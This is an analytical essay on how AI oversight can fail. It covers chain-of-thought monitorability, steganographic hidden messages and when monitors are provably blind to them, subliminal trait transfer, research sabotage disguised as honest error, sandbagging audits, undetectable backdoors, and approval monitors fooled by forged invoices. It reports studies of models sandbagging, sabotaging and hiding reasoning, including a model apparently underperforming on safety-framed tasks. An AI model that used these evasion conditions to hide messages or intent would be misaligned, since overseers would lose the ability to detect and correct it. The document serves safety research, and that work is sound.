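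Wang and colleagues tested looping more directly by varying the number of loops in a small model. They gave it questions along with a user's guess at the answer, and asked it to conceal any use of the guess. When they increased the loops from four to eight, the monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. The score also fell on engineering questions, but did not drop similarly on the other five tasks. They found no sign that looped models in general are harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. The models tested have at most a few billion parameters, and four loops is the normal setting for the one they varied, so the results may not carry over to Astra.

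Several safety experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that Astra itself alarmed them less than the precedent, which other companies might extend until nobody can read their models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* calls for companies to report regularly how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow, and to have outsiders verify the reports. A related paper, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), offers a practical way to measure how much they allow. The measure still counts a model's tokens as readable after any normal kind of further training, so it would reveal a change in architecture but not a chain of thought that training had made misleading.

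### What a second reader of the text can do

A second text monitor can correct a misreading. *Lie to Me* (2026), another hint experiment, used two automatic classifiers to judge whether models had acknowledged their hints. One found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases and the other in 82.6%, so they disagreed on at least 12.9% of cases. One of them must have been wrong in each of those cases, and a third classifier might have settled which. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to please, the gap was 43 percentage points. Monitors agree more on clearer questions. When Wang and colleagues had three models judge the logic questions, all three gave the same verdict over 90% of the time.

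But a second reader can't find a sentence that the model never wrote. In Young's experiment, no number of readers could find an acknowledgement in more than about 88% of cases. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because the classifier may have missed acknowledgements in some of the remaining 11.8%.

A monitor can detect an empty chain of thought, but this is weak evidence of misbehavior if honest work often produces one too.

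To detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down, a company needs evidence beyond the written reasoning. The monitor can also read the model's actions, as OpenAI's production monitor does. Researchers can repeat a task with a suspected influence removed and see whether the answer changes, although doing this routinely takes a lot of resources. They can also examine the model's activations.

Another option is to get the model to write more. In several of OpenAI's tests, the gap between Astra and Sol largely closed when both wrote long chains of thought, so running Astra at a higher reasoning effort might help, though it would use more computing. Training might also help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that ordinary training gives models no reason to preserve details that only a monitor would need, and describes a method that encourages models to keep them. The method substantially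 restored monitorability in models whose chains of thought had deteriorated, for instance because of pressure to be brief. Getting a model to write out a step that it can do without writing may be harder.

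## Signals hidden in ordinary-looking text and data

A model can use a sentence that is true and relevant to its task to send a particular reader a hidden message. *Steganography* hides a message in the choice among outputs that look equally innocent. Encryption, by contrast, hides a message's content but not the fact that there is a secret. In the usual illustration, from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons in 1984, two prisoners plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. The warden lets each letter through because an honest prisoner might have written it.

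A signal hidden in ordinary-looking text or data is not a coverage blind spot, because the monitor sees the whole message. Adding a second monitor would help only if messages with hidden signals differ in some way from messages without them.

### Cachin's criterion

In 1998 another cryptographer, Christian Cachin, treated the warden's job as a statistical test. *A Cryptographic Approach for Steganography* (2017) calls this the first fundamental work on the security of such schemes. Ordinary writing produces each possible text with some frequency, and so does writing that carries a message. The warden sees a text and has to decide which process produced it. Cachin measured how far apart the two are by their *relative entropy*, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

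D = Σ C(x) ln( C(x) / S(x) )

C(x) is how often ordinary writing produces the text x, and S(x) is how often writing that carries a hidden message does. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) defines a scheme as ε-secure if D is below ε and the warden reads the letters but doesn't alter them.

D limits every detector. The total variation distance is never more than √(D/2), a result known as Pinsker's inequality, so for any monitor

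detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ √(D/2)

If D is 0.02, a monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 10 percentage points. If D is zero, any given text is equally likely to appear with or without a hidden message, so no monitor can do better than chance. The intended reader can still recover the whole message because they know what each choice stands for.

### Two words and two monitors

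The online shop's agent might end each day's notes with either "all large orders checked" or "all big orders checked". An honest agent chooses between them at random, writing "large" 70% of the time and "big" 30%. A dishonest agent writes "big" only on days when a stolen file is ready for an accomplice to collect.

One monitor reads the notes for their meaning and treats the two words as the same. Another tracks which word appears.

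| | File ready on 50% of days | File ready on 30% of days |
|---|---|---|
| How often the dishonest agent writes "big" | 50% | 30% |
| Relative entropy, D | 0.082 | 0 |
| Best gap between detection and false alarms, reading for meaning | 0 points | 0 points |
| Best gap, tracking the words | 20 points | 0 points |

In the first column, the tracking monitor can flag every note that says "big", which catches 50% of the dishonest agent's notes and 30% of an honest agent's. By tallying about 125 notes, the monitor could keep both misses and false alarms to around 1%. In the second column, the dishonest agent uses each word exactly as often as an honest one, so counting words can't distinguish the two agents.

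Mahran calls a monitor blind to an encoding if no result it can compute from a single output is more likely with a hidden message than without one. He proves a general rule for when this happens (Proposition 19). If outputs are grouped into the kinds the monitor can distinguish, the monitor is blind exactly when the encoding doesn't change how often each kind appears. The monitor that reads for meaning can't tell any of the notes here apart, so it is blind in both columns. The tracking monitor can tell two kinds apart and is blind only in the second column.

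The second column, though, depends on the dishonest agent's word frequencies happening to match those of honest agents. If honest agents started writing "big" only 10% of the time, perhaps because the shop changed its house style, the dishonest agent's 30% would stand out. By Proposition 20, a monitor is blind whatever the ordinary frequencies are only if the encoding never turns an output into one that the monitor can tell apart from the original. The monitor that reads for meaning would therefore stay blind after the style change, but the tracking monitor would not. Mahran points out that a sender who relies on matching frequencies has to know what the monitor compares them with, and usually doesn't.

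Both propositions concern monitors that judge one output at a time. If the file is ready for several days in a row, "big" will appear in runs that an honest agent's random choices would seldom produce. A monitor that reads the notes in order could notice these runs even when the overall frequency of "big" exactly matches an honest agent's.

### How well current models hide messages

Language models have so far been poor at secret reasoning of this kind. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) asked five models to solve a maths or maze problem covertly while openly answering an everyday question. The models were told how to hide their work, and any separate internal reasoning was switched off. A trial counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, a monitor reading the text noticed nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered at once and when it wrote 400 full stops first.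 The last two conditions exclude problems that the model could solve without hiding any reasoning.

Karpov ran 50 trials for each of 18 combinations of model and problem type. The success rate was zero for most combinations and never exceeded 11%. Writing full stops worked better. In 128 trials, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the problem after writing full stops but not covertly, and the reverse never happened.

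Models do better when they only have to hide information they already have. When Karpov gave 34 models a sequence of numbers to conceal, Claude Opus 4.5 did best. It hid sequences totalling four digits without error 54% of the time, and it never failed with eight single-digit numbers. No model hid a sequence of 16 or more digits without error. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not detect the short sequences, although a simple program given the hiding rule could read them.

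The newest models in these tests date from spring 2026. They failed when they had to work out an answer and hide it at the same time. Astra may find this easier because it can work out much more than its predecessors without writing anything down, so Karpov's low success rates are not good evidence about Astra.

Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, show that the hidden messages a checker finds depend heavily on the patterns it looks for. They collected 7,200 texts in which three models had tried to hide messages. After studying the texts, they added six patterns to their checking program, which then found messages in 706 texts in forms that the instructions had not spelled out. The new checks matched none of 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages, so the matches are unlikely to be due to chance. The program can still find only the patterns on its list, and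 it may be missing others.

Tailor and colleagues also gave the same 158 texts to three models and asked each to recover the messages. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. All three had the general rule behind the messages, but Gemini had written 153 of the texts, which may have helped it. In a separate set of 72 texts, Claude Haiku went from recovering 5 messages to 57 once the instructions explained exactly what to extract, so most of its earlier failures could be fixed with clearer instructions.

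### Measuring who can use the message

Cachin's criterion compares suspicious writing with ordinary writing, but nobody has a trustworthy sample of ordinary model reasoning. To collect one, researchers would already have to know which reasoning is free of hidden messages. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) instead propose looking at who can use the text, in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*.

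Their method gives the text to two readers and sets both a task. The "receiver" is the model suspected of understanding the hidden message. The "sentinel" is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. Each does the task with and without the text, and its gain is the improvement that the text brings. The *steganographic gap* is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's. Dividing this by the receiver's gain gives a normalised version:

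normalised gap = 1 − (sentinel's gain / receiver's gain)

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track a series of coin flips using private code words. Its reasoning raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel trained on some of the same code words gained 37 points, so the normalised gap was 1 − 37/52, or 0.29. The gap was 0.92 for a sentinel that knew none of them. When a sentinel had more time to think about coded reasoning, it worked out the code words more often and the gap narrowed. A better sentinel can therefore recover some of these messages from the same text.

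The method can detect even messages that satisfy Cachin's criterion perfectly, because it uses the receiver's behavior after reading as evidence in addition to the text. In the shop, someone could give the notes to the suspected accomplice and to a comparable agent, and check whether only the accomplice could tell when the file was ready.

To run such a test, investigators must be able to intercept and replay the text, and to observe the receiver's response without letting it do real damage. The message must also affect the task they chose soon enough to measure, so a message about next month's plans would probably not show up. The receiver might also respond as if it had not understood the message if it picked up signs of a test, although Anwar and colleagues' experiments did not involve a model trying to do that.

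The choice of sentinel also matters. A sentinel that is worse at maths may gain less from open reasoning, or it may gain more because it needed more help to begin with. Anwar and colleagues saw the second effect with a smaller sentinel, which produced negative gaps at low levels of coding.

A text with a gap of zero can still be harmful. In another experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without naming their nationality. The tone helped it predict biased loan decisions. An ordinary model could use the tone just as well, so there was no positive gap. A monitor that wasn't checking for bias could still pass such a summary, but a second monitor that was could catch it.

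According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic was the only leading AI company to have published a test for encoded reasoning by the time of their paper. Anthropic has another model paraphrase the reasoning, trains one copy of a base model on the originals and one on the paraphrases, and compares how well the copies perform. If the copy trained on the originals performs better, their exact wording may have carried useful information. But some codes survive paraphrasing, and a paraphrase can lose legitimate steps, so either result can be misleading.

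### Subliminal learning

Data can also carry a signal that nobody meant to send. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats. The teacher then answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. The researchers train a second model, the student, on those answers and then ask it about the trait.

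Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models. They told the teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removed any answer containing anything other than such numbers and separators. The student model trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without seeing the instruction about the animal. The researchers then asked the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. In one case, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% after.

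The effect is fragile. That student was trained with a standing instruction that identified it as Qwen, its model family. When Nief and colleagues removed the instruction before asking the questions, the share fell to 12.9%. They found no transfer for dolphins, and none in Llama 3.1. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they argue that it comes from LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them.

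Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree about LoRA because they saw transfer in a small model when they trained all its weights. They also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. For each student, they trained a control on numbers from an unbiased model and measured how much more likely the student was than its control to name the animal. The table shows their results for Pythia, a family of small research models.

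| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must start from the same weights, since otherwise a bias towards cats would not correspond to the same shift in numbers in both. Tang and colleagues found that sharing starting weights helps a great deal but isn't necessary. One student that shared neither property with its teacher gained 61 points. Using a teacher from a different model family therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. However, these models are very small, and the strongest transfer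 between different Pythia models often followed long training that also made the students worse at language.

### Why reading the data does not help much

A content filter looks for references to the trait, such as a preference for an animal, and a list like "412, 533, 654" has none. A model without that preference could have written the same list. Having a hundred language models check the lists for mentions of animals would not help, because they would all correctly find none.

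The data must still differ from ordinary data in some way. If a biased teacher and an unbiased one were equally likely to produce any given file, their students would turn out the same on average. Training a student on a file and asking it one question is in effect a monitor, though one that needs a lot of compute. A gap of 35 points between student and control therefore means that the total variation distance between the two kinds of file is at least about 0.35. But a file holds 10,000 answers, and if the difference is spread across them, the distance for a single answer could be as low as 0.000035. A monitor that judges the answers one at a time could then barely tell the two kinds of data apart.

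Tang and colleagues found part of the difference in how often the biased teacher used each number. In Pythia models, artificial lists that copied only these frequencies produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. A monitor that counted numbers across a whole file and compared them with an unbiased model's could presumably flag such data, though Tang and colleagues did not test one. In OLMo, another family of research models, the artificial lists produced only 5% to 36% of the transfer. In earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers across the data removed most of the effect, so the order matters more than the counts in those models.

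More sophisticated methods can detect some traits that content filters miss. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's instruction acts like a fixed push on its activations, and that the student learns a similar push. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes identifying the trait from the changes that training made to the student's weights, without the training data. It also cites researchers who recovered a trait from the data alone by searching for a prompt that would explain it. The weight changes are information that content filters don't have, but the prompt search uses the same data those filters pass, so at least some of what they miss can be detected in the data.

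In another form of training, the student writes a passage, the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word, and the student learns to match them. Tang and colleagues screened the passages for the animal and related words, but the preference still transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. A monitor that reads only the passages has a coverage blind spot here, because the teacher's influence lies in the probabilities, not the text. Anyone who logged the probabilities could easily find some of that influence. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the training signal in one version of the method, transfer fell sharply, though not always to zero.

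### A record of where the data came from

An unbiased model and a model with an unwanted trait could happen to write files containing exactly the same numbers. A reviewer couldn't tell the files apart by their contents, but could do so with a *provenance record*, which lists where data came from and what happened to it.

Knowing which model wrote a file matters for the thousands of files that a company can't reliably sort by reading them. If the company has a record of which model wrote a file, it can question that model directly, for example by asking for its favourite animal, which takes seconds. It then doesn't have to search lists of numbers for traces of the model's character. When two files are identical, their origin makes no practical difference, since both would train the same student.

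Tang and colleagues found that teacher models with about the same preference could pass on quite different amounts of it, depending on how their own training documents had expressed it. They conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on requires looking at its training data too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models often pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a company that tests a student only for the teacher's exact trait could miss the effect.

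The record of where training data came from also has to cover earlier generations of models. A student model can become the teacher of the next one, and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that once a trait has reached the first student in such a chain, it fades only slowly. A company that records only the immediate source of its data could wrongly conclude that a model is free of a trait it inherited from several generations earlier.

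A record of who wrote each training example can also miss a hidden signal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* mentions a technique in which a biased model writes nothing and only scores existing data, and the researchers keep the examples that agree with it most. The signal then lies in which examples were kept, so the record would also have to show which model was used to select them. An agent that prepares the training data should not also fill in the record, because it could falsely name a harmless source.

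### Which of these misses another monitor can recover

| Case | Does the record differ from an honest one? | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice that shifts the usual frequencies | Yes, slightly | A monitor that tracks the words over many notes |
| Word choice that matches an honest agent's in every respect | No | Other evidence, such as what the reader does next |
| Messages in Karpov's and Tailor's tests | Yes | A monitor that knows or works out the hiding rule |
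| Number lists from a biased teacher, one at a time | Barely | Analysis of the whole file, the student's weights, or provenance |
| A teacher's word probabilities, when the monitor reads only text | The monitor has no record of them | Logging the probabilities, or provenance |

Even for recoverable misses, the choice of monitor matters more than the number of monitors. On Tailor and colleagues' 158 texts, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku together could have recovered at most 20 messages, and running more copies of either would probably have added few. Adding Gemini would have brought the total to at least 157. A company with a real case would not know in advance which model could recover the messages, or have the original messages to check the answers against.

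## Sabotage that looks like an honest mistake

Suppose a good programmer does find the line in the online shop's refund system that lets refunds with an empty currency field skip approval. The programmer can see what is wrong with the code but not whether the agent introduced the flaw on purpose, because an honest agent that forgot about empty fields could have written the same line.

A flawed line of code may not show whether the agent intended the flaw. If honest and dishonest agents write the same line equally often, even an ideal reader with the whole codebase can't tell which kind of agent wrote it. A better monitor could therefore catch the flaw as a bug and still be unable to identify it as sabotage.

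*Scheming in the wild* (2026) searches public sources for incidents of AI scheming. Some of the agents it considers delete files nobody asked them to delete, and such an agent may have had a different goal or may have misread its instructions. The project's classifier is instructed to assume an ordinary error when it is uncertain. This default will get harder to defend as models improve, because very capable agents are less likely to make basic mistakes.

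### When intent matters

The shop only has to find and correct the line to make the refund system safe. The same is true of research, because an agent that wrongly concludes a new model is safe does the same damage whether or not it meant to mislead anyone.

A careless agent leaves bugs wherever it happens to slip, while a saboteur can put them where they do the most harm or where reviewers look least. A software team can fix an honest bug and carry on, but after sabotage it should distrust everything the agent has written and probably stop using the model. Safety therefore requires checking all work that people rely on for flaws, and judging intent when making decisions about the model itself. I think finding flaws is much more likely to succeed than judging intent, because the evidence of a flaw is in the record of the agent's work.

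### Auditing research with planted flaws

Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested both tasks in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. They chose 10 new research questions in AI safety. One human researcher, standing in for a future AI saboteur, investigated each question honestly and then tried to reach a different conclusion on nine of them, in some cases twice. This produced 10 honest and 12 sabotaged projects. The sabotaged projects contained 33 planted flaws, including 17 major ones, meaning that an auditor could not recover the right conclusion without correcting them.

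Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits. They had 90 minutes for each audit and worked with the final report, the code, the results and a log of file changes and commands. They could use AI assistants, start from two AI-written audits, and rerun experiments with no limit on computing. They knew about half the projects were sabotaged.

The auditors' median estimate of the chance of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. The table shows how often a sabotaged project drew more suspicion than an honest one (guessing would give 50%). It also shows how many planted flaws the auditors identified precisely enough for their proposed fix to work.

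| Auditor | More suspicious of the sabotaged project | Planted flaws fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 59% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 74% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 alone | 73% | 32% |

The human figure of 59% has an uncertainty range of 37% to 77%, so the auditors may have done no better than guessing. The two models did better even though they could not run experiments, but they are newer than the assistants the people used. With so few projects, the differences could also be due to chance. Shenoy and colleagues did not rerun the experiments with the auditors' fixes, so nobody knows how many of the wrong conclusions an audit would have corrected.

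Auditors who found a flaw did not always suspect sabotage, and some suspected sabotage without finding the flaw. In one sabotaged project, an auditor fully identified the planted flaw but still put the chance of sabotage below 50%. No person or model found any of the flaws in the two attacks that the saboteur expected to be hardest to catch, yet the human auditors were, if anything, more suspicious of these attacks than of the others. Two attacks are too few to rely on, though.

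Auditors who found one flaw in a project could still miss others. In one project, four of the five auditors fully identified the same major flaw, but none of them found the other two major flaws.

An unexpected result gives an auditor only weak evidence of sabotage, because honest results are also hard to predict. When researchers tried to predict the results of six of the honest experiments, they got only about 40% of the answers fully right.

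A single saboteur, who had the advantage of already knowing the honest result, introduced all the flaws. The auditors' experience also varied, and Shenoy and colleagues think that auditors more familiar with AI safety research might do significantly better. The figures are useful as a rough calibration but not as an estimate of how often real sabotage would succeed.

### Honest flaws are common

Ordinary research code contains many discrepancies that nobody planted. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) looked for places where a paper's code doesn't do what the paper describes. They confirmed 129 such mismatches in 20 papers on language and vision, more than six per paper. The papers came from a collection in which every paper has at least one mismatch, so typical papers may have fewer. Many mismatches have innocent causes, such as someone updating the code after writing the paper,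 or different people writing the paper and the code.

The best models tested found 46.7% of 92 mismatches between papers and their code that other researchers had reported. When the models received the code without the paper, their detection rate fell by almost half on average. Providing the paper helps more here than adding a second reader would, because the mismatch is between the paper and the code.

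Nobody knows how common deliberate flaws are in agents' work. The UK AI Security Institute found no case in which a model sabotaged research unprompted. In Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026), Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated tasks, but the simulations gave them a reason to commit sabotage, and overeagerness explained many of the cases.

### How many flagged flaws are deliberate?

Suppose agents complete 10,000 research projects. Of these, 2,000 contain a serious honest flaw and 20 contain a deliberate one. A reviewer who finds 60% of each kind will report 1,200 honest flaws and 12 deliberate ones, so about 1% of the reported flaws are deliberate.

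If the company adds a second reviewer who is equally good and whose errors are independent of the first one's, the two together report 1,680 honest flaws and about 17 deliberate ones. The second reviewer is well worth having because the company can fix about 485 more flaws. But the deliberate share of the reports is still 1%, so the company has no better idea which flaws were deliberate. If saboteurs hide their flaws so well that a reviewer finds only 30% of them, the deliberate share of the first reviewer's reports falls to 0.5%.

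The reviewers might instead try to judge intent. In the audits by Shenoy and colleagues, people put the chance of sabotage at 50% or more in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects and 17 of 49 audits of honest ones. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only 1.6% of the projects rated that high would be sabotaged. The next table extends this calculation to more reviewers, assuming that they make errors independently.

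| Rule for flagging a project | Sabotaged projects flagged | Honest projects flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer suspects sabotage | 55% | 35% | 1.6% |
| Either of two suspects it | 79% | 57% | 1.4% |
| Both of two suspect it | 30% | 12% | 2.4% |
| All of eleven suspect it | 0.13% | 0.0009% | 59% |

Most flags are correct only when eleven reviewers have to agree on each one, and they then catch about one sabotaged project in 800. Real reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, so they would do worse. The auditors' rates might also change outside the experiment, because they expected half the projects to be sabotaged. Someone who expected 1% would presumably flag fewer projects, both sabotaged and honest.

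Extra reviewers did help find the flaws themselves. With half credit for a partial diagnosis, one human audit scored 21.9% on average, and the best answers from two audits scored 33.9%. The second score assumes that somebody could tell the right diagnosis from the wrong ones. Even together, the human and AI audits left 13 of the 33 flaws without a full diagnosis, including 5 of the major ones.

### Evidence about intent from outside the work

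*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) recommends that reviewers of AI-generated research receive the full code and the logs of the work, because the finished paper may not reveal errors in method. The auditors in the sabotage experiment had both, but they could not see the saboteur's reasoning because the logs did not record it.

A model's written reasoning can be strong evidence of its intent. The UK AI Security Institute gave models research tasks in which earlier steps had begun to undermine the work. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, and in most of those its reasoning did not match its output. A reviewer who read only the output would have missed the mismatch.

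Comparing many tasks can reveal a pattern that no single task shows. Shenoy and colleagues describe a report in which OpenAI gave Astra coding tasks that were alike except that some were framed as safety research, and Astra completed fewer of those. Much of the gap remained after OpenAI removed cases where Astra openly refused or stated that it meant to withhold help. Any one of the remaining failures could look like an ordinary failure. The comparison shows that the framing affected Astra's completion rate, but it doesn't establish why.

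Auditors can also examine the model instead of its work. At Anthropic, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two benign models. However, the three models had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

### The sandbagging audit

A model *sandbags* when it hides how capable it is, for instance by deliberately failing a test of dangerous skills. This is a simple form of sabotage disguised as error, since each wrong answer looks like one a weaker model would give. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, measured how well auditors can detect sandbagging.

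One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, trained to imitate a smaller model unless their input contained a password. The other three were benign, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A second team had to work out which models were sandbaggers. It had a trusted small model for comparison and spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, but it was not allowed to train the models.

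The second team correctly classified one of the five models. It suspected all three benign models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger. Cedar had learned to copy the smaller model's word probabilities, and the team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts.

The team was also 95% sure that a benign model called Yew was sandbagging, though the rules of the game gave them some reason to overstate their confidence. Yew was a copy of the trusted small model, padded to look bigger with layers that did nothing. The team expected a bigger model to do better, so they mistook Yew's ordinary failures for deliberate ones.

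The team then had a further 80 hours in which it could train the models. It trained a suspect on a single correct solution written by a stronger model and measured how much the suspect improved on the rest of the test. Cedar improved greatly on many tests, and the team's suspicion of it rose from 25% to 96%. The team also stopped suspecting one of the benign models, but it had no time to train Yew and still suspected it at the end.

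The final score was only two out of five because the team now cleared Oak, the sandbagger it had caught before. Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks, and the team had no time to train it on those. Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on hacking tasks after the game, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points. They believe that rise would have been enough to catch it.

Improvement after training is evidence of sandbagging but not proof, because benign models can improve too. One benign model gained 10 points on science questions after seeing a single solution. Several models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way and the solution they were shown contained the winning moves.

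Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on the task before relying on its score, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. The training should bring out the model's real ability if it was sandbagging and do little harm if it wasn't, so developers don't have to determine intent. But models trained to hide their ability behind a password may be easier to unlock this way than models that choose to underperform for their own reasons.

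### Why training the model gives a new record

Imagine two models that both score 40% on a test and make the same kinds of mistakes, but one is weak and the other is only pretending to be. If their transcripts are alike, no number of readers can tell them apart. An auditor then trains both on one correct solution, and the weak model scores 42% while the other scores 75%. The auditor could not have worked out either new score from the old transcripts, because the scores depend on what the models' weights contain, and it took the training to make that show in their behaviour.

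The data-processing argument therefore does not rule out success here. It limits what anyone can extract from an existing record, but the training gives the auditor a new record from the model.

Giving the model a new prompt also produces a new record, which helps only if it differs between sandbaggers and benign models. The record is less useful in this case because a sandbagger can keep pretending in its reply. In the audit, many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, raised the benign models' scores as much as the sandbaggers' or more.

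Another intervention is to add random noise to a model's weights. Tice and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Mahran discusses, did this to models that had been told to underperform. Noise normally makes a model worse, but these models improved in all 17 combinations of model and test, probably because the noise disrupted the deliberate underperformance before it damaged the underlying skill. Taylor and colleagues got more ambiguous results when they added noise to the activations of their own models.

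### Perfect imitation of a weaker model

Mahran's Corollary 17 describes a limit on judging a model by its behaviour alone. If a strong model can tell apart every pair of inputs that a weaker model can, there is a way for it to give exactly the weaker model's reply to every input. If it does so, no evaluator that sees only behaviour can tell the two models apart, however hard the questions or perceptive the evaluator. If the imitation is imperfect, the evaluator has a chance only on inputs where the replies differ in a way it can perceive.

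The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each reply depends only on the current input, as Lemma 4 also assumes.
- The strong model knows how the weaker one behaves, including its particular mistakes, and is able to compute the same replies. The corollary shows that a perfect imitation exists, not that a real model could find it or would want to.
- The evaluator sees only the behaviour of an unchanged model. Further training and added noise both change the model, so the corollary does not cover them.

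Cedar came close to meeting these conditions. Its makers trained it on the smaller model's outputs, so it did not have to work out how a weaker model would fail. The imitation was not perfect, because Cedar answered to its full ability when it received the password. The auditors could enter any input but had no way of guessing the password.

Mahran adds that an evaluator who notices a model differs from the weaker one has not shown that the model is concealing anything, because some honest model could behave in exactly the same way. This point also applies to honest-looking bugs. To infer concealment from behaviour, the evaluator has to assume something about how honest models behave. The auditors reasonably assumed that a bigger model should score higher, which led them to the wrong verdict on Yew.

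### Backdoors that nobody can find

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that a malicious developer can put a backdoor into any machine learning model so that people who can only query the model can't detect it. For certain training methods, they prove that the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone who has the model's architecture, weights and all its training data.

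The proofs assume that some mathematical problems would take any realistic computer far too long to solve, a standard cryptographic assumption that much online encryption also relies on. An ideal reader with unlimited computing power could find the difference between a clean model and a backdoored one, but no monitor that anyone could build would find it. Such a miss therefore counts as recoverable under the definition used here, even though it is unrecoverable in practice.

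The stronger claim applies only to particular ways of training a classifier, which companies don't use to train large language models, and it assumes that the developer deliberately plants the backdoor. It gives no reason to think that current models contain one. But it does mean that full access to a model's weights isn't always enough to rule out a backdoor.

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and others on this approach, which resembles the advice to train away possible sandbagging without first deciding whether a model is sandbagging.

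## More monitors or more sources of evidence: the payment-approval experiments

A company that wants more oversight can add monitors that read the evidence it already has, or give its monitors new evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, preprint, October 2026) compares the two. In its experiments, an agent proposes a payment, and AI monitors decide whether it goes through.

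### Three judges and a forged invoice

In Zanolini's example, three strong models judge an accounts agent's proposal to pay a supplier. They all read the invoice email, in which an attacker has replaced the supplier's account number with the attacker's own. The proposed payment matches the invoice, so the judges all approve it. Adding a fourth judge or using a more capable one wouldn't help, because the email doesn't show who owns the account. This is an unrecoverable miss, like the thief's archive address at the online shop.

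Suppose instead that one judge reads the invoice, another reads the company's own vendor record, and a third reads the supplier's web portal. The forged invoice deceives only the first judge. The other two see a different account number and refuse the payment, even if they are cheap models.

| Situation | All three judges read the invoice | Each judge reads a different record |
|---|---|---|
| Correct payment, genuine records | 3 approve | 3 approve |
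| Fraud that matches a forged invoice | 3 approve | 1 approves |
| Correct payment, but someone has altered the invoice | 0 approve | 2 approve |

When all three judges read the invoice, the fraud and the correct payment in the first row both get three approvals, so no voting rule can separate them. With three records, a rule that requires two approvals decides every row correctly. Requiring three approvals would also stop the fraud, but it would block the correct payment in the last row.

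Accountants have long checked payments against records that the person requesting the money doesn't control, and Zanolini doesn't claim the principle is new. But AI monitoring designs seldom use it. In the designs Zanolini reviewed, each monitor usually sees the agent's whole activity, and only one design gives different monitors different sources of evidence.

### Twelve monitors on three sources

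Zanolini used four small models with published weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B. One copy of each model read the invoice, a second read the vendor record and a third read the portal, which made twelve monitors. Every monitor also saw the user's request, the proposed payment and the agent's written justification for it. The vendors were fictional. Each source alone was enough to check the account and the amount.

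A monitor could err by approving a fraud or by blocking a correct payment. Zanolini tried to cause both errors by tampering with one source, putting misleading text in the justification, or combining the two. An attack counted as reliably fooling a monitor if it produced the wrong verdict on at least half of the payments tested. Without an attack, no monitor approved any of 20 frauds, and each blocked at most 3 of 20 correct payments.

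A pilot with 2,200 test cases put both errors on one list and failed the criterion Zanolini had set for moving to a larger study. The results suggested that the two errors followed different patterns. Because this idea came from the pilot data, Zanolini tested it on 6,560 new cases in a pre-registered confirmation study, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for passing before running any model.

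### Wrong approvals followed the source

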